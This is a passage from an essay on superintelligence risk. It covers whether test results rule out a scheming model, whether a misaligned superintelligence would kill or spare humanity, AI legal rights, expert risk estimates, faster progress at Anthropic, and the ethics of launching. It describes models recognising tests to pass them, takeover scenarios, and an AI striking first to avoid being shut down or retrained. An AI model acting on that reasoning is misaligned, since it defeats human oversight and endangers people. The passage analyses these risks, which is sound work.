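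It is also hard to infer from current models' good behaviour that a superintelligence would behave well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case for low risk partly on the claim that current models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, a claim that would not hold for a superintelligence. The company also acknowledges that models' abilities and dispositions might change suddenly as they grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

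A good test result is far weaker evidence of good intentions if a model can recognise tests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is a schemer, and that a well-disposed model would pass a set of tests 95% of the time. If a schemer could not recognise the tests and passed only 20% of the time, a pass would lower the chance that the model is a schemer to about 2%. If a schemer recognised every test and always passed, a pass would raise the chance slightly, to about 10.5%. Present models probably fall between these cases. A superintelligence would be closer to the second, so the same perfect record would be much weaker evidence of good intentions than it is for Claude Opus 5.5.

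## Would people survive a superintelligence that did not share their goals?

Experiments on present models provide evidence about whether a superintelligence would try to take control, but very little about how it would treat people afterwards. If a misaligned superintelligence controlled the world's computers, factories and armies, and nobody could take them back, people's survival would depend on whether its reasons for killing them outweighed its reasons for sparing them. Some of those who fear a takeover expect everyone to die in it, while others who fear it just as much put the odds of survival at about even.

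### Why it might kill people

People could still be dangerous to a superintelligence that had defeated them. Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, points out that if humans could build one superintelligence, they could build another, which might be a serious rival. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them all closely enough to prevent this.

People also occupy resources that a superintelligence could use. The prime-hunting machine could use the ground under a wheat field and burn the wheat for energy. Soares recalls that burning everything alive on a square metre of land releases about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight there, though he hasn't checked the figure for years. That is a small gain, but an indifferent machine would have no reason to forgo it.

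Even if a superintelligence never wanted the land, its industry might make Earth uninhabitable. Enough factories and power stations would heat the planet until the oceans boiled. A shell of solar collectors around the Sun, known as a Dyson sphere, would leave Earth to freeze. People would die as a side effect of these projects.

In a comment beneath Soares's essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agrees that industry could kill billions but thinks that conflict is the greater danger. If several AI systems were at war, a lead of a few days might decide which of them won, so none could risk slowing down to protect people. A fairly weak system might also kill many people during a takeover because it had no other way to ensure it won, while a very powerful one would have less need to. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make people almost no threat using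 less than a trillionth of its resources. Soares's point about rivals is therefore most worrying just after a takeover, when the winner's position is still insecure.

### What it would cost to leave people alone

Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius r of about 6.4 million metres, at a distance d of about 150 billion metres. By the time sunlight has travelled that far, it has spread over a sphere of radius d, so Earth's share of it is:

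πr² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. A superintelligence could surround the Sun with collectors, leave a gap for the light that reaches Earth, and still keep more than 99.9999999% of the total.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues that the main drawback for a superintelligence of keeping people alive would probably be delay. Expanding carefully enough to do so might slow its industry by less than a month, and he thinks it would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. The fraction is tiny because a month is so short compared with the time those resources would last. If they would last ten billion years, a month is about one part in 120 billion.

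Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), accepts that a superintelligence would give up very little by leaving Earth its sunlight, but denies that this will save anyone. The luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion. In proportion, Earth's share of the Sun's light is like $77 of that fortune, and Arnault doesn't send $77 to strangers just because they would like it. Readers objected that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, by one estimate, and that people would only be asking to keep sunlight they already have. These are fair objections to the example, but Yudkowsky's point is that Arnault would spend the $77 if he wanted the result, and that his wealth doesn't make him want it.

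Whether a superintelligence would keep people alive depends more on whether it values their survival than on how much of its resources this would take. Suppose it values all the resources it could ever use at 1, and keeping people alive would use one billionth of them. If it values human survival at one millionth, saving people is worth a thousand times what it would give up. But if it values human survival at zero, it won't give up even a billionth of a billionth. The size of the solar system therefore doesn't protect people by itself, though it greatly reduces how much a superintelligence would have to care about them to keep them alive.

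An impatient system would also lose more from a delay. If it valued everything 10% less for each year it had to wait, it would lose about 0.8% of the total by waiting a month, which is eight million times a billionth. Greenblatt adds that impatience has a good side, since such a system would gain less from a slow takeover and might prefer a quick deal with people.

The resources needed to spare people also depend on what the system preserves. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or roughly two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output. Growing their food would take much more, but still far less than all the sunlight that reaches Earth. A system with only a weak preference for keeping people alive might therefore move them into a shelter and boil the oceans.

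### Would it care even slightly?

Christiano thinks it quite likely that a superintelligence would care about people enough to spend such a small share of its resources on them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting wild places and honouring gods they doubt exist. He expects the preferences of AI systems to be messy too, so a civilisation that had built a system and dealt with it for years could easily end up among the things that system cared about. He could understand someone who put the chance that it would care this much at 50%, but not at 10%.

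Soares replies that making a superintelligence care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as giving it the right goals. He thinks a superintelligence is moderately likely to care about something rather like people, but this might not help them. People who liked certain things about wolves bred dogs, and they exterminated wolves across much of Europe. A superintelligence that liked certain things about people might similarly make creatures that suited it better and have no further use for people.

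Training on human writing gives Christiano's side some support. If Marks and colleagues are right that language models build their characters from that writing, those characters probably include some concern for existing people. That concern would still have to survive the later training that might produce a misaligned superintelligence. Christiano's argument requires only a trace of it to survive, but Soares doubts that a trace would keep its meaning in a mind with enormous power to act on it.

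Slight concern for people would also do little to restrain a system during the takeover. If killing a billion people raised its chance of winning from 90% to 91%, the gain would be worth 1% of everything it wanted. If sparing those people were worth only one millionth of everything it wanted, the gain from killing them would be ten thousand times larger.

### Doubts about who is watching

A superintelligence could not be sure that its victory was real. Somebody more powerful might be running it in a simulation to find out how it treats a defeated species. Christiano suggests that people might do this in worlds where they kept control, by simulating AI systems that believe they have won and rewarding those that behave kindly. Even a small chance of such a test could be enough to make the system spare people. If sparing them meant giving up one billionth of its potential resources, and it saw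 a one-in-a-million chance of receiving 1% of those resources as a reward, the expected reward would be ten times what it gave up.

A superintelligence might also expect to meet other powers later. Aliens who cared about weak species might offer it something in exchange for living humans, or might distrust a machine that had killed its makers. Greenblatt also includes the possibility of acausal trade, in which two parties that can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will reciprocate.

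These considerations give an indifferent system some reason to be careful, but nobody knows how it would weigh them. An unknown watcher might reward speed or cruelty instead, although Greenblatt thinks few powers would have reason to want people harmed. The system would also have to care about what such watchers could offer. Even if it did, it might keep only a record of each person's brain to sell later, which Soares considers plausible but many people would not call survival.

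### Would trade give it a reason to keep people?

People who think, as Thompson does, that even an indifferent superintelligence might prefer trade to robbery often appeal to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Suppose a machine can make 1,000 sensors or 100 chairs in an hour, while a person can make one sensor or one chair. The machine gives up ten sensors for every chair it makes, but the person gives up only one. If the person makes chairs and trades each one to the machine for five sensors, both are better off.

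But the person might still starve. The machine will never give more than ten sensors for a chair, because it could make its own chair in the 36 seconds it takes to make ten sensors. An hour of the person's work is therefore worth at most 36 seconds of the machine's time. If the land and power that feed the person for an hour could run the machine for two minutes, an hour's work won't buy an hour's food. A law-abiding machine would outbid the person for the land, and one that nobody could punish would take it, because it would gain two minutes of running time and lose at most 36 seconds.

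Horses could still pull carts after the invention of the car, but in many places their work no longer paid for their hay. As *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes, there are far fewer horses now, and people keep them largely for entertainment. Yudkowsky gives a human example, the European seizure of Native American land. Europeans could have traded peacefully instead, but the land was often worth more to them than anything its owners could sell.

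Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a whole economy. It uses a standard model in which the wage is:

wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b

L is total labour, human and artificial, K is capital, such as machines and buildings, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b add up to less than 1 if production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.3, multiplying both labour and capital by a million would cut wages by about 75%, unless technology also became four times as productive.

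Technology might well improve that much and keep wages high for years. But it can't improve for ever, while the number of AI workers could keep growing until land and energy ran short. In the past, wages could not stay below what a person needs to live, because workers starved and the shortage of labour pushed wages back up. AI workers that needed less energy than people would remove that floor. The essay's author guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Both guesses are for an ordinary market economy, in which people could still live on savings, rent or public support. After a takeover, they would keep those only if the superintelligence allowed it.

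### Legal rights as a basis for peace

Trade might do more good if it began before a takeover, while people and AI systems could still hurt each other. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that current law pushes the two sides towards war. An AI system is its developer's property, and a developer that finds it misaligned will want to switch it off or retrain it. A capable system expects this and has reason to strike first, which gives people reason to strike before it does.

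They call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. For example, each side might get 3 points if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack, while a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 4 and leaves the opponent with 0. By attacking, a side gets 4 instead of 3 against a peaceful opponent, and 1 instead of 0 against a hostile one. Both sides therefore attack and get 1 each.

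Salib and Goldstein propose giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue over harm, as companies can. An AI system might then supply a cancer treatment in return for computing time to use for its own goals, and a court could enforce the bargain. No court could enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, because nobody would be left to sue. But many small bargains could make peace too valuable to give up. In the example, if trade is worth an extra 3 to each side, lasting peace is worth 6 and a surprise attack is still worth only 4. Neither side then gains by striking first, although each would still attack if it expected the other to.

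They think other legal changes would work less well. Threatening to punish a misaligned system hardly deters it if it already expects to be shut down. The system would find it hard to rely on a right not to be shut down, since people might withdraw the right later, and the right would take from people whatever it gave to the system. Trade is different because both sides gain.

Salib and Goldstein say that these rights are no panacea, and that their case assumes people will still have something valuable to offer. They expect this to last longer than many people think, partly because of comparative advantage. But if human goods and services became worth so little that trade added only 0.5 to the system's payoff, its payoff from peace would be 3.5, and attack would again have the higher payoff. The rights could bring this about sooner, since a system that owns property can buy the robots that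 make human labour unnecessary. Once a superintelligence had taken control, a court could protect people only if the superintelligence chose to obey it.

### How hard would it be to kill everyone?

A system that wanted people dead, or didn't mind if they died, would still have to replace the people who mine the metals, make the chips and build the power stations that AI systems depend on. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, writing in the magazine *Noema* in 2023, consider this a serious obstacle. A superintelligence would presumably understand this and try to preserve humanity, unless machines could do all of that work, including transport between stages. It might also kill huge numbers of people if it controlled weapons of mass destruction. Richards and colleagues argue that each major step towards full automation or autonomous weapons would give people a chance to see the danger growing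 and intervene.

This is a good reason to doubt that a system would kill everyone the day after it took over, but a weaker reason to expect people to live for long, because the system could keep them at work until they had built their own replacements. The warnings might also be easy to miss, since a mine or chip factory that runs without workers looks like a commercial success and its owners would have good reasons to build it. After a takeover, people might understand the warnings but be unable to act on them.

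Killing everyone would be difficult. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people live in scattered places and varied conditions, and that some could adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 80 million survivors, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why they would die too. One possible explanation is that a superintelligence might stay in control after the initial disaster. A pandemic eventually runs out of people to infect, but a superintelligence could boil the oceans, which would threaten every shelter on the planet, or keep looking for survivors if it saw them as a danger.

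### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt gives numerical estimates for many of these possibilities in what he calls low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. If misaligned AI systems took over, he expects that about half of all people would die and that the chance of extinction would be about 25%. He counts people as dead if the systems change them so much without their consent that they become someone else.

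Much of the danger in his estimate comes from the system's industrial expansion. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the system would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and about an 80% chance that a slight motive would be enough, which together give an almost 70% chance that it would spare them. Some systems might care more than slightly, and others might not want to expand quickly, so he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity at 25%, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He adds a 4% chance of extinction because the system wants people dead or wants to change them in a way that amounts to killing them. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of humanity on average, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone.

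The total depends heavily on the 85%. One reader of the notes put the chance that AI systems would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%, counting the influence of aliens and other outside powers. With 12% in place of 85%, the chance that a slight motive exists and is enough falls from almost 70% to about 10%. No experiment has yet shown which figure is closer to the truth.

### Survival without control

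Greenblatt does not think this disagreement should change what most people do about AI risk, because a takeover that killed nobody would still disempower humanity. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats this outcome as a likely result of the present course of AI development. People would survive, perhaps very comfortably, because AI systems would care slightly about their welfare and could provide for them using few resources. But humanity would receive only a tiny part of what it might otherwise have had.

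Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people could be disempowered without a violent takeover, by handing over one important decision after another until they had no realistic way to take them back. Handing over decisions is harmless as long as people can still replace the system or overrule it.

The reasons a superintelligence might have for sparing people are much weaker as reasons for giving them back control. Keeping people alive might take a billionth of its resources, so being willing to give up a millionth for their sake would be more than enough. Letting people decide what happens to those resources could mean giving up nearly all of them, which is far more than the same level of concern would justify.

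## How large is the risk, and how much risk could be acceptable?

Greenblatt's estimates assume that a takeover has already happened. Deciding whether a lab may continue also requires an estimate of how likely a takeover is, and there are no past superintelligences to base one on. The available figures are personal judgements by researchers and forecasters, who have often answered different questions about different periods.

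### What experts estimate

In the largest survey of this kind, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The survey took place in October 2023 (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). One question asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered this version of the question, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures.

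The question set no deadline and covered disempowerment as well as extinction, so 5% is not the chance that AI kills everyone in the next few years. The answers are also three years old and may no longer reflect what researchers think. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a further round in 2024.

Estimates of the risk depend heavily on who is asked. Organisers of a public event on the subject at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, and the mean answer was 50.5%. People who attend an event about existential risk are probably more worried than most. Surveys of researchers may lean the other way, since people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to work on it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of this bias and adds that small changes in wording can produce substantially different answers.

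*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a more recent study of lesser disasters. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers in between. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks. The study counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is roughly what Anthropic raised from investors in November. If the world carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Even with practical precautions, five remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

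Experts also disagree about what AI will be able to do. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the panel put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), a mathematician at Anthropic claimed in November 2026 to have proved one of them, the Riemann Hypothesis, with Claude's help. If the proof holds up, the experts who gave low odds were too cautious about mathematics, but this would not show that they were wrong about extinction.

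Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who thinks the hard part of alignment is still to come, gave a much more alarming figure in September 2026. After Coxon resigned, Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues really do believe AI could kill all humans, and he put the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10%, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint. The AI Impacts question covers a broader outcome and a longer period, so a 10% answer to it would imply far less danger than Hubinger's 10%. Spread evenly over ten years, a 10% risk is about 1% a year.

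### Faster progress at Anthropic

Several forecasters became more worried in November 2026, when METR reported on how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. They estimated that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

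Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. The scores come from well-specified tests and may improve faster than a model's performance in messier work.

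A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was more reassuring about the present. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which Rodriguez describes as the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one.

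The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless labs deliberately slow down. They mean a system so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of this before 2029. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Seven months earlier, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) put Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automation of software engineering, a less demanding milestone, at mid-2028.

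Others think they went too far. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that the evidence favours earlier dates but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, using a measure similar to METR's, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that records of how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google show much weaker performance than benchmarks suggest. Between June and October, the length of tasks OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than popular forecasts implied.

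None of this evidence concerns the goals of a superintelligence, but building one sooner can still raise the risk over a given period. Suppose a superintelligence, once built, has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the chance that somebody builds one within ten years rises from 50% to 80%, the ten-year risk of catastrophe rises from 10% to 16%. If the rush also leaves less time for safety work and raises the 20% chance to 30%, the ten-year risk rises to 24%.

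### Are the warnings marketing?

Investors may pay more for a product that could end humanity because the danger makes it sound powerful. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) raises the possibility that experts are exaggerating what AI can do in order to gain funding or stay relevant. Anthropic's shares reached 17% above their offer price on the first day, so the warnings in its prospectus evidently did not deter buyers.

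*Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, replies that executives' motives have no bearing on how smart machines would behave. It points out that researchers with no company to promote were warning of the danger years before the labs existed. People outside the industry have worried too. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, put the risk at perhaps 15% in 2023 and called that an optimistic answer. Executives also don't always play up the danger. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but left this out when he listed his concerns to Congress in 2023.

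In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) thinks it "too glib" to explain the views of either worried researchers or sceptics by self-interest. He observes that many worried researchers have given up fortunes they could have made at the labs. Sceptics may hope to get rich from AI, but they have an even stronger interest in staying alive. He thinks both sides are sincere and start from different assumptions.

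If a lab would issue the same warning whether the true risk was 1% or 30%, the warning is not evidence of how large the risk is, and anyone who had estimated the risk at 10% before reading it should still estimate 10%. Lowering the estimate because the lab has a motive to exaggerate would be a mistake, unless the estimate already relied on the lab's word. A lab's claims that its safeguards work deserve the same suspicion, because they also help it sell its products.

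Some sceptics do address the technology. Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, told the Bloomberg columnist that bottlenecks on intelligence would take years to solve. The computer scientist Andrew Ng once compared the fear of extinction to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Masad's point is a reason to expect slower progress, and OpenAI's modest results give it some support. But if the bottlenecks only delay a superintelligence, the danger still comes later, though people have more time to prepare for it.

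### The danger of an obedient system

Estimates of the chance that AI escapes human control leave out the harm people might do with an AI that obeys them. An aligned superintelligence, one with exactly the goals its developers intended, could still do terrible harm if they intended it to obey its user and the user wanted that harm.

Nielsen asks what would happen if a doomsday cult had such a system. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons. It killed dozens of people, but its attacks had only limited success. A superintelligence's advice might make up for such a group's incompetence.

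Nielsen's deeper worry is that science may contain what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could kill nearly everybody. Nobody knows of one, but a superintelligence might discover in a few years what would otherwise take centuries. Developers can train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but others may be able to undo that training. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to make an openly available model much more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent.

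Humanity has usually coped with dangerous inventions by dealing with problems as they appear, and in future it would have AI to help. For example, companies that make DNA could screen orders, and police could watch for unusual purchases. Nielsen expects this to work well at first, but doubts it would keep working if a superintelligence produced new weapons faster than institutions could respond. He also notes that some simple weapons are very hard to defend against. The size of the risk depends heavily on whether a recipe for ruin exists.

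People could also use an obedient superintelligence to rule everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that a small group with sole control of one might be able to take over the world, and that probably nobody can be trusted with so much power. If many groups had one, any of them could attempt a takeover. The paper describes a dilemma in which aligning AI to prevent a takeover by machines creates the risk of a takeover by people.

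They don't think the dilemma is inescapable, because some ways of aligning a system need not make misuse easier. A system that cared about people in general might refuse to help its owner stage a coup. But they argue that many current techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse by making systems more useful to whoever controls them.

A lab can reduce the risk of a takeover by machines and still increase the total risk. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 10%, and the chance of catastrophic misuse if there is no takeover is 5%. The combined risk is 14.5%. If the lab then makes its system more obedient, and this cuts the chance of a takeover to 5% but raises the chance of misuse to 12%, the combined risk rises to 16.4%.

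### A taxi and a bridge

People who agree on the size of the risk could still disagree about whether a lab may take it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi carrying you and your two closest family members towards a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap to save five minutes. Any sane passenger would refuse, because there is a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

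Häggström compares this to a lab's decision to release a new model that might seize control of the world. He thinks the lab has even more reason to hold back than the driver, because it doesn't know the probability of disaster, eight billion lives are at stake instead of four, and it hasn't asked those people for permission.

The taxi case is easy to judge because the passengers gain so little. If the four people in the car have 40 years left on average, a 1% chance of killing them all means an average loss of 1.6 years of life, while arriving early saves them 20 minutes in total. The loss is about 42,000 times the gain. Now suppose that one passenger is having a heart attack, and that reaching hospital five minutes sooner would raise her chance of survival by ten percentage points. The jump would save 0.1 lives on average and lose about 0.04, so the passengers might reasonably agree to it.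 The benefit of a superintelligence that cured most diseases would be more like improving her chance of survival than like arriving five minutes early. The taxi case therefore shows that a 1% risk of death can be far too high when the gain is small, but not that it is too high whatever the gain.

Scott Aaronson doubts that training would give a superintelligence goals like making paperclips. Häggström reports that Aaronson would accept at most a 2% risk of extinction from AI, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". Aaronson accepts that much because other dangers also threaten humanity and AI might help to avert them. Häggström won't name his own limit, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts at a double-digit percentage. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

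A limit of 2% for AI as a whole is much stricter than a limit of 2% for each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, the cumulative risk would pass 50% with the 35th release. The risks would not be independent, since successive models have much in common, but the total could still be unacceptable even if each lab took a risk that seemed acceptable on its own.

### Launch now, wait or never launch

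A simple calculation helps to compare the options. Let the present course, in which nobody ever builds a superintelligence, have a value of 1. Let a superintelligence that treats people well have a value of 2, and a catastrophe a value of 0. If p is the risk of catastrophe, then:

value of launching = 2 × (1 − p)

This is greater than 1 whenever p is below 50%. At a risk of 20%, launching is worth 1.6, so it looks much better than never launching.

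But a lab could also wait. Suppose that ten years of safety research would cut the risk to 10%. Launching then would be worth 1.8, less whatever people lose through the delay. Waiting is better than launching now unless that loss is more than 0.2, or 0.02 a year. Someone who compares launching now only with never launching would miss this option and take twice the necessary risk. The comparison assumes that other labs wait too, and that the research works. If ten years of research reduced the risk only to 18%, waiting would be worth 1.64 before subtracting the loss from delay, and a loss of more than 0.004 a year would favour launching now.

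The value of 2 is only a guess, and the answer depends on it. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones studies this trade-off and pays particular attention to how quickly extra income loses its value. Suppose that a person's life is worth 6 units at today's income, and that a superintelligence would double that income six times. If every doubling added half a unit, life would be worth 9, and the gamble would be worth taking at any risk below a third. If the first doubling added half a unit and each later one added half as much as the one before, life could never be worth more than 7 however rich people became, so the highest acceptable risk would be about 14%.

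Better health would raise the acceptable level of risk more than greater wealth would. A person with plenty of money may have little use for more, but twice as many good years could be worth nearly twice as much. Much of the case for taking a large risk therefore depends on the hope that a superintelligence would help people live longer.

### People alive today and people not yet born

Defenders of rapid progress stress that delay leads to deaths. About 60 million people die each year, and if a superintelligence would bring cures, some people who could have lived will die during each year of waiting. Most governments and charities give great weight to people who exist now, so this moral view is not unusual.

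Suppose, very generously, that a successful superintelligence would end all deaths at once. If the world launches one now with a 20% risk that it kills everyone, 1.6 billion of the world's eight billion people die on average. If the world waits ten years and the risk falls to 10%, about 600 million people die of ordinary causes during the wait and the launch kills another 800 million on average, for a total of 1.4 billion. Waiting saves more lives, but the difference is fairly small. If the risk fell only to 15%, the total would be 1.8 billion and launching now would be better.

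On these assumptions, a low risk justifies only a short delay. Someone who puts the risk at 2% thinks a launch would kill 160 million people on average, which is fewer than die in three years anyway, so they should reject a three-year delay even if it would remove the risk completely. At Hubinger's 10%, a delay of up to about 13 years would be acceptable if it removed the whole risk. In practice the acceptable delays would be longer, since no superintelligence could cure everyone on its first day and some deaths, such as those in accidents, might continue. If a superintelligence prevented only half of all deaths, the acceptable delays would be about twice as long.

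Counting future generations gives a very different answer. Häggström cites Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. If extinction would prevent all those lives, cutting its probability by one percentage point would save 10¹⁴ of them on average. At the present rate, it would take more than a million years for that many people to die, so almost any delay that made a superintelligence safer would be worth it.

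Many people distrust a calculation in which hypothetical people outweigh everyone alive by such a margin. Defenders of fast development add that nobody can reliably predict how a choice made today will affect the world in a million years. Häggström has some sympathy with concern for future generations, but he considers it impractical and unnecessary to argue from it, because a danger that might kill his readers by 2030 is reason enough to act.

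Waiting has a downside even for those who care most about the distant future. If nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers carried a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and a superintelligence would remove that risk, ten years of waiting would add about one percentage point of risk. The wait would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by ten points, but not if it lowered it by half a point.

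### Who has agreed to the risk?

Bostrom, in a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Everyone now alive will die without some medical breakthrough, so a dangerous operation may be better than none. An 80-year-old with ten years left who accepts a 20% chance of death now loses two years on average, and might gain decades. A healthy child with 75 years left loses 15 at the same risk. The 80-year-old may reasonably want the operation and the child's parents may reasonably refuse it, but the decision whether to build a superintelligence would apply to both.

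A surgeon must also get the patient's consent. Häggström admits that this rule is hard to apply to technologies that affect everybody. If everyone had a veto, one person could stop almost any large project, and much of the progress that made people richer would never have happened. But without a veto, some people must bear a risk they would have refused.

People already accept many risks that they never individually agreed to. Every driver endangers pedestrians, for example, but the danger to each pedestrian is very small, most of them benefit from road transport, and they can vote for politicians who promise lower speed limits. A 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade is a vastly larger risk, and no court could compensate the victims.

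Defenders of speed can answer that a delay also affects people without their consent. A woman dying of cancer has not agreed to wait ten years for a superintelligence that might have cured her. Her complaint is as strong as that of someone a superintelligence kills only if killing people is no worse than failing to save them. On many moral views killing is worse, and a lab may not risk billions of lives just because it expects to save slightly more. People who judge acts only by their consequences see no deep difference between the two, so for them the answer depends on the earlier calculations.

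Häggström proposes a democratic decision as an alternative to individual consent. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it well, and he says no such election has happened yet. Such a vote could allow a lab to take some risks that it has no right to take by itself. The consent would still be imperfect, because children could not vote, and a superintelligence built in California would endanger people in Kenya who had no vote in the election.

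## What does an investor's money change at a lab?

Even if a lab does wrong by imposing a large risk on everyone, buying its shares may not increase that risk. The effect depends largely on who receives the money. In a primary purchase, the investor buys new shares and the company gets the money, while in a secondary purchase the money goes to an existing shareholder. Even money that reaches the company may change little, because somebody else might have supplied it. The counterfactual effect of a purchase is the difference between what happens if the investor buys and what would have happened otherwise.

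### Who receives $10,000

A donor who gives $10,000 to a non-profit lab, as OpenAI's first backers did on a much larger scale, gets no shares in return. The donor may ask the lab to spend the gift on safety research, but if the lab already planned to spend $1 million on safety, it can put the gift towards that budget and move $10,000 of its own money to training, leaving safety spending at $1 million.

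Money invested in an early private round also goes entirely to the lab. When Tallinn led Anthropic's first round in 2021, the company had no product to sell, so its investors paid for nearly everything it did. But employees and early backers of private companies often sell their shares to new investors, and the company gets nothing from these secondary sales.

Most of the money in Anthropic's public offering went to the company as new capital. After setting the price, Anthropic sold another 147 million shares to its underwriters, the banks that ran the sale, for $12.2 billion. Anthropic (2026) reported raising a final total of about $91.6 billion before fees, not counting the private placement. Its seven founders sold the remaining shares, about 2% of the total, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). So of every $10,000 spent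 at the offer price, an average of about $9,790 went to Anthropic and $210 to the founders.

Anyone who bought shares on the stock exchange the next day paid an existing shareholder. WGCU reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. If an investor who had paid $83 for a share sold it at the opening price, the investor received $111.50 and made a profit of $28.50. Anthropic had already received its $83 and got nothing from the resale.

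The first days of trading are a partial exception. Underwriters commonly sell more shares than the basic offering contains. If the price then rises, they get the extra shares from the company at the offer price. If it falls, they can buy those shares for less on the exchange, and the company raises less. Strong demand on the exchange therefore probably helped Anthropic raise the additional $12.2 billion, although the price would have stayed above $83 without any one small buyer.

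If Anthropic made up 2% of an index fund, a saver who put in $10,000 would own about $200 of its shares, which the fund would normally have bought from other shareholders. Index funds can matter more as a group. Investors in the offering knew that these funds would soon have to buy Anthropic, and may have paid more for new shares because they expected to resell them to the funds.

### How the share price affects a company

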